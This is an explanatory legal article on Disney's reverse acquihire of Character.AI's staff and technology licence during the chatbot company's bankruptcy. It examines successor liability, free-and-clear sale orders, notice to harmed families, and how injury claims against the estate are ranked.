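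Executives also owe a duty of loyalty until they leave. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a law-book publisher secretly helped a competitor recruit the publisher's staff before moving there himself. The California Supreme Court held both the president and the competitor responsible. Siegler writes that Anand brought "a lot of his technical team" to Disney, but that is not evidence that he did the same. Character.AI had agreed to let Disney recruit certain employees, so it knew about the hiring.

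Disney had good reason to get that permission in writing, even though California law favoured Disney. Companies that show confidential information to a possible buyer often make the buyer promise not to recruit their employees, and Disney had signed a non-disclosure agreement on August 19. California courts do not reliably enforce such promises, but a dispute over one could have delayed the deal. The written permission also makes it harder for Character.AI, or anyone who later controls its legal claims, to argue that Disney lured the team away unlawfully.

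### How Disney lends the staff back

The hiring left Character.AI with 18 people to run a service with more than 20 million monthly users. Under the two companies' transition services agreement of September 18, Disney lends former Character.AI employees back to keep the platform running.

Such agreements are common when a company sells one of its divisions. The seller usually keeps handling payroll or computer systems for a few months, until the buyer can take over. In this deal the buyer is helping the seller instead, with Disney lending Character.AI employees to look after a platform that Disney is not buying.

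The loan also protects the creditors, because a chatbot service that stopped working would quickly lose subscribers and advertisers. Smirks and Pangs would probably not have offered more than $32 million for it in that state. But the loan made Character.AI dependent on one of its bidders for the staff it needed to stay open.

Both sales should close around December 31, nearly three and a half months after the signing, and the loan would have to run until then to cover the whole sale process. Smirks and Pangs may need help for longer because it is buying the platform without most of the people who built it. According to Rijo, the court's bidding order came with a template for a transition services agreement. The template was probably meant to show bidders what temporary support they could expect after a purchase.

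The company receiving such services normally pays for them, often at cost. Anything Character.AI pays Disney under the agreement reduces the cash left for creditors. But Character.AI no longer pays the wages of 66 people, which saves it about $1.9 million a month if they earned the average for its workforce.

### The advance payment and the exclusivity promise

Disney probably paid the $5.5 million advance under the Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement, which was attached to the services agreement. Rijo reported on October 13 that Disney had already paid $7.5 million, but that figure may include something else, such as $2 million for services or a deposit that Character.AI would have to return if Disney lost. The $5.5 million is the safer figure for the advance on the price because the states used it to calculate what a rival would have to bid.

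Disney's $5.5 million advance would have covered about three weeks of Character.AI's losses at the August rate, close to the time between the signing and the bankruptcy. But Character.AI could have paid its bills without the advance, because it still had $59.4 million in the bank on October 12. The agreement's title suggests that Disney paid early in return for exclusivity.

Exclusivity here almost certainly applies to the negotiations, since the licence itself is non-exclusive. In a standard exclusivity agreement, or "no-shop", the seller promises for a fixed period not to look for other buyers, negotiate with them or give them confidential information. The buyer can then spend money on lawyers and technical checks without worrying that the seller will use its offer to get a better one. Character.AI had been talking to a second party in September, and an ordinary no-shop would have required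 it to stop.

Character.AI's promise not to seek other buyers cannot have kept rivals away for long, whatever period the contract set. On October 13, 25 days after the signing, the company asked the court to approve rules that invited competing bids. A company in Chapter 11 has to seek the best available price for its creditors, and a judge would be unlikely to enforce a promise not to do so. After October 13, Disney's protection came from its position as stalking horse bidder.

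### What counts as a reverse acquihire

In an acquisition, one company takes control of another, usually by buying its shares or merging with it. People also use the word for the purchase of all or nearly all of a company's assets. The difference matters for lawsuits because a buyer of only the assets can usually avoid taking on most of the company's debts.

An acquihire is an acquisition made mainly to hire the staff. The buyer often closes the product soon afterwards. In 2010, for example, Facebook bought most of the assets of Drop.io, a file-sharing service, largely to get its founder, Sam Lessin.

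In a reverse acquihire, a larger firm hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology without buying the company. The startup formally continues under the same owners. Siegler calls such a deal a "hackquisition". The licence lets the recruits keep working with the technology they built, and the fee gives the startup's investors something in return for losing the team, since they would have good reason to sue if they got nothing.

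The structure can also avoid or delay a merger review. US law requires companies to notify the competition authorities before buying shares or assets worth more than a threshold that is now well over $100 million. Job offers don't count towards it, and non-exclusive licences generally don't either. This matters a lot in deals worth billions, but it cannot explain Disney's choice, because its bid and the winning bid for the platform together total not much more than $52 million.

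### Google's 2024 deal

Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024, for about $2.7 billion. It rehired the founders, Shazeer and de Freitas, and hired some of the research team. Google's licence was non-exclusive and covered the language model technology Character.AI had at the time, according to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*. Most employees stayed at Character.AI, and its general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive.

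Much of the money went to shareholders. Investors were bought out at about $88 a share, according to a press report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. That was roughly 2.5 times the price in the 2023 funding round, which valued the company at $1 billion, and implies a value of around $2.5 billion, close to the reported total. Investors received the kind of return they would expect from a sale, although Google did not take over the company.

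The deal therefore closely fits the definition of a reverse acquihire. The researchers who moved went to work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The deal also changed Character.AI's plans, and its leaders told staff that the company would switch to openly available models such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

A company that pays for staff risks losing them later. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in 2026, after less than two years. Siegler regards Google's whole deal as a failure and the licence as effectively worthless, partly because Google had taken the staff who made the technology valuable. Calling the licence worthless goes too far, because Google could use the technology from 2024 onwards, and its value to Google then need not match the price of a licence from a bankrupt company two years later. But Shazeer's departure helps explain why Disney would spread retention payments over two years.

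### Two other AI deals

*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* places Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI in a pattern that included Microsoft's deal with the chatbot company Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, a startup that built AI agents. Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan in March 2024, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Press reports put the payment at about $650 million, of which around $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence and the rest for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. The legal releases in Disney's deal give it similar protection from lawsuits.

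Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the Inflection deal even though Microsoft had bought no shares. It decided in September 2024 that hiring nearly the whole team and licensing Inflection's technology amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. A regulator can thus treat a reverse acquihire as an acquisition for the purpose of merger review.

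As in the Character.AI case, Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, left the rest of the business to another buyer. Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence and to hire Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers. Three days later another AI company, Cognition, announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf, including the product, the brand and the remaining staff. Smirks and Pangs would take over the rest of Character.AI, but very few staff would be left.

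| | Reported cost | People who moved | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most staff | The company continued with a new business |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | The company continued, with most of its staff |
| Google and Windsurf, 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive and some researchers | Cognition bought it |
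| Disney and Character.AI, 2026 | $20 million, plus about $180 million in pay over three years | The chief executive and most staff | Smirks and Pangs won it at auction |

### How Disney's deal compares

Disney's deal has the basic features of a reverse acquihire. Disney hired the chief executive and most of the team and took a non-exclusive licence, but did not buy the company itself. Google's rights were also non-exclusive, although Siegler contrasts them with the "actual IP" that Disney was getting.

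Disney's deal is closer to Microsoft's than to Google's in the share of staff it took. Disney hired about 77 per cent of Character.AI's workforce, whereas most employees stayed after Google's 2024 deal. Disney's deal also did not involve the return of star researchers that made Google's so expensive, because Anand was a hired manager rather than a founder.

Disney is also buying the company claims, so its deal includes a small purchase of assets, which the usual definition of a reverse acquihire leaves out. Because Character.AI is bankrupt, the licence and the claims need a judge's approval after a public auction. Google and Microsoft negotiated in private with companies that could still make deals without a court's approval.

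Disney's deal differs from Google's mainly in who receives the money. Google's fee was large enough to buy out Character.AI's investors at a profit, so they had little reason to use their power to block the deal. Disney's $20 million goes to the bankruptcy estate, which must pay creditors before shareholders. Most of Disney's spending goes directly to its new employees, and people with claims against Character.AI, including injured users, cannot collect from that money.

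## Why the lawsuits stay with the bankrupt company

The families' claims are against Character Technologies, and hiring its staff does not transfer those claims to Disney. An employer is liable for what its employees do while working for it, not for what they did in an earlier job. An engineer who worked on a harmful chatbot at Character.AI might still be personally liable for that work, but hiring the engineer would not make Disney liable.

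The licence could expose Disney to Character.AI's liabilities, because a company that acquires another's property sometimes takes them on. State law decides when this happens, whether or not the seller is bankrupt, but federal bankruptcy law lets a judge give the buyer extra protection. Disney has asked for that protection, although state law alone would probably defeat most attempts to hold it responsible for Character.AI's past.

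### Buying shares and buying assets

A company is legally separate from its shareholders, so it keeps the same property, contracts and debts when someone buys all its shares. If Disney had bought all the shares of Character Technologies, the company would have become a Disney subsidiary, and the families could have continued suing it.

If Disney had bought Character.AI as a subsidiary, Disney itself would not normally have had to pay damages, because shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. But a family that won in court could have collected from everything the subsidiary owned, including the technology Disney had just paid for. Disney would also have had to keep the subsidiary separate, since merging it into another Disney company would have made that company liable.

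In an asset purchase, the contract lists the property being sold, and the seller normally keeps its debts. Bondoro's *Francesca’s Acquisition* summarizes an unrelated bankruptcy sale with typical terms, under which the seller alone is responsible for any liability that the buyer has not agreed to take on.

Such a clause binds only the companies that sign it, not an injured child. The buyer's protection against outsiders comes from a general rule of state law that a buyer of assets does not take on the seller's liabilities. The reasoning is that a sale at a fair price does not hurt creditors. If a company sells code worth $20 million for $20 million, its creditors can collect from the cash instead of the code.

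### When a buyer inherits liabilities

That reasoning fails if the seller gets too little, or if its owners keep the business and leave the debts behind. State courts therefore make exceptions, which make up the law of successor liability. The wording differs from state to state, but most courts recognise four exceptions.

| Exception | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agrees to take on the liability, in words or by its conduct | The buyer of a car dealership promises to honour the old repair warranties. |
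| De facto merger | The parties call the deal an asset sale, but it has the effect of a merger | A small brewery exchanges everything it owns for shares in a larger one, then dissolves. |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is really the seller under another name | The owners of a roofing firm facing a lawsuit move its vans and staff into a new company of their own. |
| Fraud | The parties make the sale to keep property away from creditors | A builder about to lose a lawsuit sells its cranes to a friend's company for $1. |

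Courts deciding whether a sale was a de facto merger usually ask whether the seller's shareholders became shareholders of the buyer and whether the seller closed down. They also ask whether the buyer took on the debts needed to keep the business running, and whether the managers, staff and operations stayed the same. Many states require the overlap in shareholders, so a cash purchase rarely qualifies.

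In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), the California Supreme Court said courts had held a buyer liable as a mere continuation of the seller when the sale left no adequate payment for the seller's unsecured creditors, or when at least one person was an officer, director or shareholder of both companies. Later California decisions require inadequate payment, so that overlap alone is not enough.

*Ray v. Alad* also added a fifth exception. A man had fallen from a defective ladder, but its manufacturer had sold the business and dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders under the same name. The buyer met none of the four traditional exceptions, but the court held it liable. The court reasoned that the sale had left the injured man with nobody else to sue, that the buyer could spread the cost of such injuries across its customers, and that a company profiting from the old name should also bear the burdens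 that came with it.

Lawyers call this the product line exception. Courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington have adopted versions of it, but those in most other states have rejected it. Character.AI is a California company and families have sued it in several states, so whether a buyer of the platform is liable could depend on which state's law applies.

### How a bankruptcy sale protects the buyer

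Outside bankruptcy, a buyer might have to argue about these exceptions in one state after another. Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code offers a way to settle the matter in one court. It lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if at least one of five conditions holds:

1. The law outside bankruptcy would allow a sale free of the interest.
2. The holder of the interest consents.
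3. The interest is a lien, meaning a right over property that secures a debt, and the price is higher than the total value of the liens on the property.
4. There is a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid.
5. A court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest.

The fifth condition fits an injured child's claim best because the child would be suing for money. The fourth may also fit, since no court has decided whether Character.AI was at fault. The company could also invoke the first by arguing that state law normally lets a buyer take assets without the seller's debts. The third doesn't apply to the families because they hold no liens.

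Courts often treat people who received notice of a sale and did not object as having consented to it. An early version of Character.AI's bidding rules included a paragraph to that effect, but the company dropped it after the October 30 hearing, as Rijo reported. The company can still argue at the sale hearing that silence amounts to consent, but it cannot cite the bidding rules for support.

Sale documents often don't specify which of the conditions has been met. Bondoro's example states only that one or more of them has. For Character.AI, the bigger legal question is whether a lawsuit over a chatbot is an "interest in property" at all.

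### What counts as an interest in property

On a narrow reading, an interest in property is a right over a particular thing. A bank's lien on a factory and a neighbour's right to cross its land would both count. A worker injured in the factory has a claim against the company that ran it, but no right over the building. If section 363(f) covered only rights over the property itself, a buyer could take the factory free of the bank's lien and still face the worker's lawsuit as the company's successor.

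The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind bankruptcy judges in Delaware, rejected the narrow reading in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). American Airlines had bought most of the assets of TWA, a bankrupt airline, in 2001. Some TWA employees had discrimination complaints pending, and a group of flight attendants held travel vouchers from TWA's settlement of a sex discrimination case. The flight attendants and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law wanted American to be liable for both as TWA's successor.

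The court held that both kinds of claim were interests in the property sold. The employees had no rights over TWA's aircraft, but their claims were connected to TWA's assets because they arose from its use of those assets to run an airline. The fifth condition was also met, because a court could put a money value on the complaints and the vouchers. The claims therefore did not pass to American.

The court was also concerned about fairness between creditors. Most of TWA's creditors could collect only from what remained in the bankruptcy. If the discrimination claimants could also sue American, a solvent company, they might be paid in full while creditors with equal or higher priority were not. Buyers would also expect such lawsuits and offer less, leaving less money for the other creditors.

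A good objection to this is that the word "interest" excludes little if it covers any claim connected with a company's operations, since nearly every claim against a business arises from the use of its property. Congress could have written "any claim" but did not. Companies and claimants still litigate what "interest" covers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) described a case in Delaware's federal district court over whether it includes a buyer's obligations as a successor under federal labour law.

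The objection will not help the families much, because Judge Brendan Shannon, who is hearing the case, must follow *Trans World Airlines*. A claim over a harmful chatbot arises from running the platform, much as the TWA complaints arose from running an airline. The connection is closest for Smirks and Pangs, which is buying the platform itself, and a little looser for Disney, which would receive only permission to use some of the technology. But the chatbots ran on Character.AI's technology, so the judge could reasonably find a connection for Disney too.

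Character.AI has requested broad protection for both buyers. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* proposes to sell or license the assets free of "all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" to the fullest extent that section 363 allows. The word "claims" goes beyond the statute's "interest", but *Trans World Airlines* supports including it, at least for claims connected with the assets.

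### People who never heard about the sale

The US Constitution limits even a broad sale order. A court cannot take away someone's legal rights without due process, which normally includes notice and a chance to object. In the dispute over General Motors' ignition switches, the buyer lost part of its protection years after the sale.

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009 and sold its business to a new company, usually called New GM, about six weeks later. Under the sale order, New GM took the assets free and clear of most claims against the old company. Some of the old company's cars had a faulty ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. New GM began recalling the cars in 2014, and their owners sued.

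In 2016, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed that a bankruptcy court could protect a buyer from successor liability claims that arose from the seller's ownership of the assets. But the court found that the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had records of who owned the cars, so it should have notified those owners directly instead of relying on newspaper announcements. New GM therefore could not use the sale order to block their claims.

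New GM had argued that better notice would have changed nothing, because other people had objected to the same protection in 2009 and lost. The Second Circuit was not persuaded, because the sale terms were partly negotiated and the parties needed a quick deal. The owners might have won better terms if they had been able to reveal a deadly defect during the negotiations.

In the Third Circuit, *Chemetron v. Jones* (1995) sets the rule on notice. A bankrupt company must directly notify creditors it knows about and those it could identify with reasonable effort. It can notify unknown creditors through published announcements, and it need not try to find everyone it might have harmed. The claimants in *Chemetron* had lived near or visited a neighbourhood with contaminated dump sites, and the court held that newspaper notices were enough for them.

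Character.AI relied on blog posts and links in its app to notify most users. This may be defensible for the great majority, who have nothing to claim, but it is riskier for children who were harmed. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), more than 2.1 million of the platform's US accounts are registered to minors, out of more than 21 million in all. A notice in the app reaches the child who uses it, but a parent would usually have to sue, and the parent may never have opened the app. A child who left the platform in 2024 might not see the notice either.

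Character.AI may also be able to identify some of the users at greatest risk. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which relays the attorney general's press release, reports that the company's data includes risk scores for users it had flagged. If a score marked a child as in danger, the family could argue that the company should have written to them directly. But a score alone does not prove that the chatbot injured the child, and the company could answer that it would have had to read millions of chats to find the real claimants. The outcome would depend on what the scores measure and how many users have them.

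The attorneys general also allege that Character.AI told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users. If this is true, the situation resembles the General Motors case. But most owners of cars with the faulty ignition switch could not have known about the defect, while news organisations had reported the allegations against Character.AI for two years. A family that already knew a chatbot had hurt its child would have less reason to complain of secrecy. The allegation matters more if the bidders learned of a danger that no family could have discovered.

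Families also had little time to object, because Character.AI posted the court-approved notice on its blog on November 5 and objections were due on November 18. After that date, the notice allowed a few further objections to the auction and the winning bidders, but it barred objections to the choice of a bidder that was already a stalking horse, such as Disney. At least one child did take part in time. On October 29, a minor identified as A.D. filed a statement on the bidding rules through a guardian, Rijo reported. After that filing, A.D. would find it hard to argue that nobody had given notice of the sale.

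### People harmed only after the sale

Someone who has not yet encountered a dangerous product cannot object to a bankruptcy sale, even if the seller publicises the sale well. Courts therefore have to decide when an injury claim begins. This is difficult in product cases because years can pass between a company's mistake and the harm.

The Third Circuit's decision in *In re Grossman's* (2010) involved a woman who bought building materials in 1977 that allegedly contained asbestos. The retailer filed for bankruptcy in 1997, and she fell ill about a decade later. The court held that her claim arose when the materials exposed her to asbestos, before the bankruptcy, even though she had no symptoms at the time. But it left open whether the bankruptcy could end a claim she had not known about, since that depended on due process.

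Under this approach, a child who used Character.AI before the bankruptcy may already have a claim, even if the psychological harm becomes clear only in 2028, while one who first uses the app after the sale has no claim yet.

In *In re Grumman Olson Industries* (2012), a federal district judge in New York considered an injury that happened after a bankruptcy sale. A company had bought a bankrupt manufacturer's business in 2003 under a court order that made the sale free and clear of claims. In 2008, a FedEx driver was hurt in a truck the manufacturer had built years earlier. The judge held that the order did not prevent the driver from suing the buyer, because the driver could not have had notice of a claim before the accident. The driver still had to prove under state law that the buyer was a successor. The decision does not bind Delaware judges, but the due process argument would be the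 same there.

### What the buyer does itself

A free and clear sale protects the buyer from claims over the seller's past conduct, but not from claims over the buyer's own conduct after the sale. Some owners accused New GM of its own wrongdoing after the sale, such as hiding the defect, and the Second Circuit held that the sale order did not cover those claims.

Like Disney, Google held a non-exclusive licence from Character.AI, and it had hired the company's founders. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case refused to dismiss the claims against Google, holding that Garcia had alleged enough to continue on the theory that Google had helped to build the product, partly by supplying a component. A licence to use the technology after it was built would not have been enough to keep Google in the lawsuit.

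Disney's position is more complicated than that of a licensee that only receives code, because it has been lending staff back to Character.AI since September. If one of those employees carelessly switched off a safety filter in November and a user was harmed, the user might sue Disney. When one company lends workers to another, the company that controls the task is usually responsible for mistakes in it. Disney would therefore argue that Character.AI controlled the work. The services agreement probably gives Character.AI that control, but a court would also look at who actually made the decisions.

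### Could Disney be a successor at all?

Even if a family were free to sue Disney over Character.AI's earlier conduct, its claim would have to fit one of the successor liability exceptions. The exception for buyers that assume the seller's liabilities looks unpromising, because public descriptions of the deal mention no promise by Disney to pay for injuries. A de facto merger would be hard to show because Disney is paying cash, so Character.AI's shareholders do not become Disney shareholders through the deal, and because the platform is going to another company.

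The hiring gives the family a better argument for mere continuation. Disney took the chief executive and most of the staff, and Anand's move meets at least the literal wording of the shared-officer test in *Ray v. Alad*. According to the states' objection, as Rijo described it, the September contracts dealt specifically with up to six "Key Employees". But Anand did not run both companies at once, and the two have different owners. Under the later California cases, the family would also have to show that Disney paid too little. That is difficult after an open auction, though critics can question how open it was.

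Proving fraud would require evidence that the parties meant to put assets beyond creditors' reach, and that depends partly on whether the buyer acted in good faith. Disney had warned about dangerous chatbots a year earlier, so it knew of possible claims. But knowing about a seller's debts does not by itself make a purchase fraudulent, because otherwise nobody could safely buy from a troubled company.

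The product line exception fits Disney the least of the exceptions. In *Ray v. Alad*, a company bought a ladder business and kept selling the same ladders under the same name. Disney is not taking the Character.AI app or brand, and it gets nothing from users' loyalty to them. Smirks and Pangs is a much closer match because it plans to run the same service for the same adult users.

The licence also strengthens Disney's case, because successor liability developed for buyers that took over a business, not for companies that only have permission to use its code. If a licence were enough, Google would have become responsible for all of Character.AI's liabilities in 2024, and so might every other company that licensed the same code. Businesses routinely license software from one another without being treated as successors.

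Still, courts look at the substance of a deal, and a family could argue that the licence should not be considered alone. Disney wants the judge to approve the September and October contracts as what the notice calls one "integrated transaction". A family could cite that phrase as evidence that Disney took the leadership, workforce and technology together, leaving little but a brand and a list of users. This is the best argument for treating Disney as a successor, but the auction result weakens it, because another buyer offered more than $32 million for what remained.

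Courts have handled virtually no bankruptcy cases about AI assets, according to *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis. A judge would therefore have to apply rules developed for factories and products such as ladders to a mixture of code, know-how and people. Disney would probably win, but its lawyers could not promise that every court in every state would agree.

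### What Disney gains from the sale order

If Disney is probably not a successor anyway, the main benefit of the sale order is that Disney could avoid proving this repeatedly. Successor status under state law depends on facts such as the price and the overlap in staff, so a family's lawsuit might survive an early motion to dismiss. The family could then get access to Disney's internal documents, which would put pressure on Disney to settle. The order lets Disney argue at the start that the family cannot bring the claim.

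Disney could also take the dispute back to the bankruptcy court. A buyer did this in *In re Bowflex, Inc* (2025), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey. Bowflex made exercise machines, and another fitness company bought its business in bankruptcy. The buyer and the trust winding up Bowflex later asked the bankruptcy judge to enforce the court's earlier orders against four named people. They relied on protections including an injunction and a "gatekeeper" provision, which typically requires people to get the bankruptcy court's permission before they sue.

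The injunction in Disney's proposed order would be most useful in unclear cases, such as a claim that describes Disney as Character.AI's partner instead of its successor, or one about the weeks when Disney's staff were on loan. Rijo reported the banker's evidence that legal risk drove other buyers away, which helps explain why Disney would want wide protection even against weak claims.

The injunction is also easiest to challenge in those cases. Section 363(f) removes interests in the property sold, but a claim that Disney's own employee injured someone is not an interest in Character.AI's code. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a Chapter 11 plan cannot end people's claims against a third party that is not itself bankrupt (in that case the Sackler family, who owned the opioid maker Purdue) unless those people consent. The ruling concerned reorganisation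 plans, not asset sales, so it does not forbid free and clear orders. But an order that excused Disney's own wrongdoing would come close to what the court rejected.

The order also gives Disney little protection when it might need it most. If a court later found that a family had no proper notice, the family could sue Disney despite the injunction, but to hold Disney liable it would still have to prove that Disney was a successor. A lack of proper notice would be more serious for Smirks and Pangs, because the product line exception might then apply to it in California or Pennsylvania.

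### A child harmed on the platform in 2024

Suppose a 13-year-old in California talked to a Character.AI chatbot every day in 2024 and began to self-harm after it encouraged the idea. The parents have not sued or settled. Their claim is against Character Technologies, and they are unsecured creditors in its bankruptcy. They might have a separate claim against Google if they could prove it helped build the chatbot.

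If the parents received proper notice, a sale order in the expected form would bar them from suing Disney or Smirks and Pangs as a successor. The harm came from running the platform before the bankruptcy, so their claim closely resembles those in *Trans World Airlines*. The parents would have to collect from the money the estate received.

The result could change if the parents discovered the chats only in 2028. Under *Grossman's*, their claim would still date from 2024, but they could argue that a notice in an app they never used could not take it away. If a court agreed, they could try to hold Smirks and Pangs liable under California's product line rule. Smirks and Pangs might reply that the bankruptcy, not its purchase, left the parents with no one to sue. A claim against Disney would face the same problems, because Disney had no part in the 2024 conversations and did not take over the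 product.

### A child harmed on the platform in 2027

Suppose a 15-year-old opens an account in March 2027, gives a false age and is harmed by a chatbot that Smirks and Pangs operates. This child had no contact with Character.AI before the bankruptcy and so had no claim when the sale closed. The family would sue Smirks and Pangs for its own conduct, and the sale order would not be a good defence.

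Smirks and Pangs might blame the old company for training the model badly. But Smirks and Pangs would have chosen to keep the model running, and the harmful replies would have come from a service it controlled. The cars with faulty ignition switches had left the factory before New GM existed, whereas a chatbot keeps producing new replies after it is sold, which makes them harder to blame entirely on the previous owner.

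The new owner would also know about the risk to children. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 and in 2026 announced closer monitoring of conversations. Leaving under-18s' accounts out of the sale does not remove children who claimed to be adults. If Smirks and Pangs relaxed the old safeguards, or knew that children were getting round them, the family would have a stronger case. Chatbot safety laws that take effect in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut on January 1, 2027, could add duties that did not exist in 2024, though Bot Mutiny's summary does not describe their requirements.

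A judgment might still be hard to collect. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs is a company formed in November 2026 and wholly owned by Octave Fund I, a venture fund. The fund would not normally have to pay the company's debts, so the family would depend on the company's own money and any insurance.

Disney would not be liable just because it had a licence to some of the same technology. The family would need evidence that Disney had done something to cause the harm, for example that its employees were still running the safety systems in March under an extended services agreement.

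If a teenager used the platform from 2024 to 2027, the part of their claim about conversations before the sale would belong in the bankruptcy, and the new owner would be responsible for its own conduct afterward. If the teenager became depressed, experts might find it impossible to say how much each period contributed, and the bankrupt company and the new owner would each have a reason to blame the other's period.

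### A child harmed by a Disney chatbot in 2027

Finally, suppose Disney uses the licensed code to build a talking character for children and launches it in June 2027, and the character encourages an 11-year-old to stop eating. The family would sue Disney directly, without needing successor liability, because Disney made and released the product. The sale order would not protect Disney, because the claim arose after the sale and concerns Disney's own decisions.

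Under ordinary product liability law, a company is responsible for its finished product even if a supplier made the defective part. Disney would therefore probably be responsible for a fault in its product, even one in code that Character.AI wrote in 2023. A company can try to recover its loss from the supplier, but Disney would have little chance of doing so because Character.AI would be bankrupt and would have sold its assets.

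The family could use the 2025 letter, in which Disney called Character.AI's chatbots dangerous to children, as evidence that Disney knew the risks of such technology. It could also question the former Character.AI engineers about what had gone wrong before. If Disney had ignored a known danger, a jury in many states could add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, to the victim's compensation.

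The family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective or that Disney was careless, and that this caused the child's illness. Disney might argue that a conversation is speech, not a product. In the Garcia case, the judge allowed product liability claims over defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed, but the case settled before an appeals court could review that distinction. Disney would have these defences whether it licensed the chatbot's code from Character.AI or wrote it itself.

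## What the families and the states can still recover

If sale orders bar the families from suing Disney or Smirks and Pangs over past harm, the families can still collect from Character.AI's estate and from other people and companies that may share the blame. Bankruptcy law controls payments from the estate, while claims against the others depend mostly on ordinary injury law and available insurance.

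### A family's lawsuit after the filing

The bankruptcy filing set off the automatic stay, a rule in section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code that halts nearly all lawsuits and debt collection against the bankrupt company. It took effect on October 12 without a judge's order. Families could no longer continue their lawsuits against Character.AI or file new ones. Without the stay, the first creditors to win a judgment could take all of the company's assets.

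A family can ask the bankruptcy judge to lift the stay. Delaware judges usually follow *In re Rexene Products* (1992). They weigh the burden on the bankrupt company against the harm that delay would do to the family, and ask whether the family's case has some chance of success. The judge is more likely to lift the stay if the family promises to collect only from the company's insurance, since other creditors then lose little.

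A family that wants a share of the estate must file a proof of claim, a short form stating how much the company owes and why. The court sets the deadline, called the bar date. If Character.AI disputes a claim and the family misses the deadline, the family normally gets nothing. A judge can excuse a late form under *Pioneer v. Brunswick* (1993), depending on the reason for the delay, its length and its effect on the case. Governments get at least 180 days from the bankruptcy filing, until about April 10, 2027, to submit their claims.

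Character.AI can object to a claim, and a court must then decide whether a chatbot caused the harm and how much compensation is due. Bankruptcy judges decide most disputed debts, but federal law (28 U.S.C. § 157(b)(5)) requires a district court to try personal injury and wrongful death claims, either in the district handling the bankruptcy or in the one where the claim arose. The family also keeps any right to a jury. A Colorado family could ask for a trial in Colorado, but the district court in Delaware would choose the location.

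A claim over a suicide clearly falls under this rule. The claim of a child who saw sexual content but suffered no physical injury is harder to classify, because some judges limit "personal injury" to bodily harm and others include emotional harm. Under the narrower reading, the bankruptcy judge could value the child's claim without a jury.

Most of these claims probably won't reach trial. Trials would use up money that could go to creditors, so bankrupt companies usually settle such claims or set up a procedure that pays a fixed amount for each kind of harm.

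The families who settled in January 2026 don't have to prove their injuries again. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, writes that Megan Garcia's case ended in a settlement and dismissal in October. If Character.AI still owes any of these families money, that family has an unsecured claim for the unpaid amount.

A family that received its money shortly before the bankruptcy could have to return it, because the estate can sometimes recover payments that an insolvent company made on old debts in the 90 days before filing, which here means since July 14. Money that came straight from an insurer is generally safe. But Character.AI's insurers reimbursed the company for some settlements, which suggests that it paid first, so a dispute is possible.

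### Where an injury claim ranks

Secured creditors collect first. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, including lawyers' fees and the bills the company has run up since October 12. Certain debts that Congress gave priority follow, such as recent wages up to a limit and many taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims.

Nearly all the families' claims are ordinary unsecured debts. Congress gave priority to people hurt by a drunk driver, but no similar rule covers a child hurt by a product. A parent whose child died therefore ranks equally with a software supplier with an unpaid invoice.

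The date of a child's injury can change where the family ranks among creditors. In *Reading v. Brown* (1968), a fire spread from a bankrupt company's building while a court-appointed receiver was running the business. The Supreme Court treated the neighbours' losses as a cost of the bankruptcy, which put them ahead of creditors from before the bankruptcy. By the same reasoning, a child injured by the platform's negligence in November 2026, after the bankruptcy began, could collect before one injured in 2024.

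The company cannot easily use a settlement to avoid this order of payment. In *Czyzewski v. Jevic* (2017), a bankrupt trucking company tried to end its case with a settlement that paid lower-ranking creditors but skipped former drivers, whose wage claim ranked higher. The Supreme Court held that a judge could not approve this without the drivers' consent.

### What a state can still do

Section 362(b)(4) exempts governments from the stay when they enforce public safety and consumer protection laws. So Pennsylvania can continue to seek an order that stops chatbots from posing as doctors, and Kentucky can ask a court to make the company protect children better.

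Such an order can fall within the exception even if it costs the company money. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), Pennsylvania had ordered a bankrupt coal company to repair damaged land. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that the stay did not block the order, because the state was trying to prevent future harm, not collect a debt.

A state can usually ask its own court to set the company's penalties, but it cannot then seize the company's bank account to collect them. It has to file a proof of claim and wait with the other creditors.

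If the sale closes, the states' right to seek orders against Character Technologies will be much less useful, because the company will no longer run a chatbot. A state that wanted to change the platform would have to deal with Smirks and Pangs, and any new lawsuit would have to be about what Smirks and Pangs itself did.

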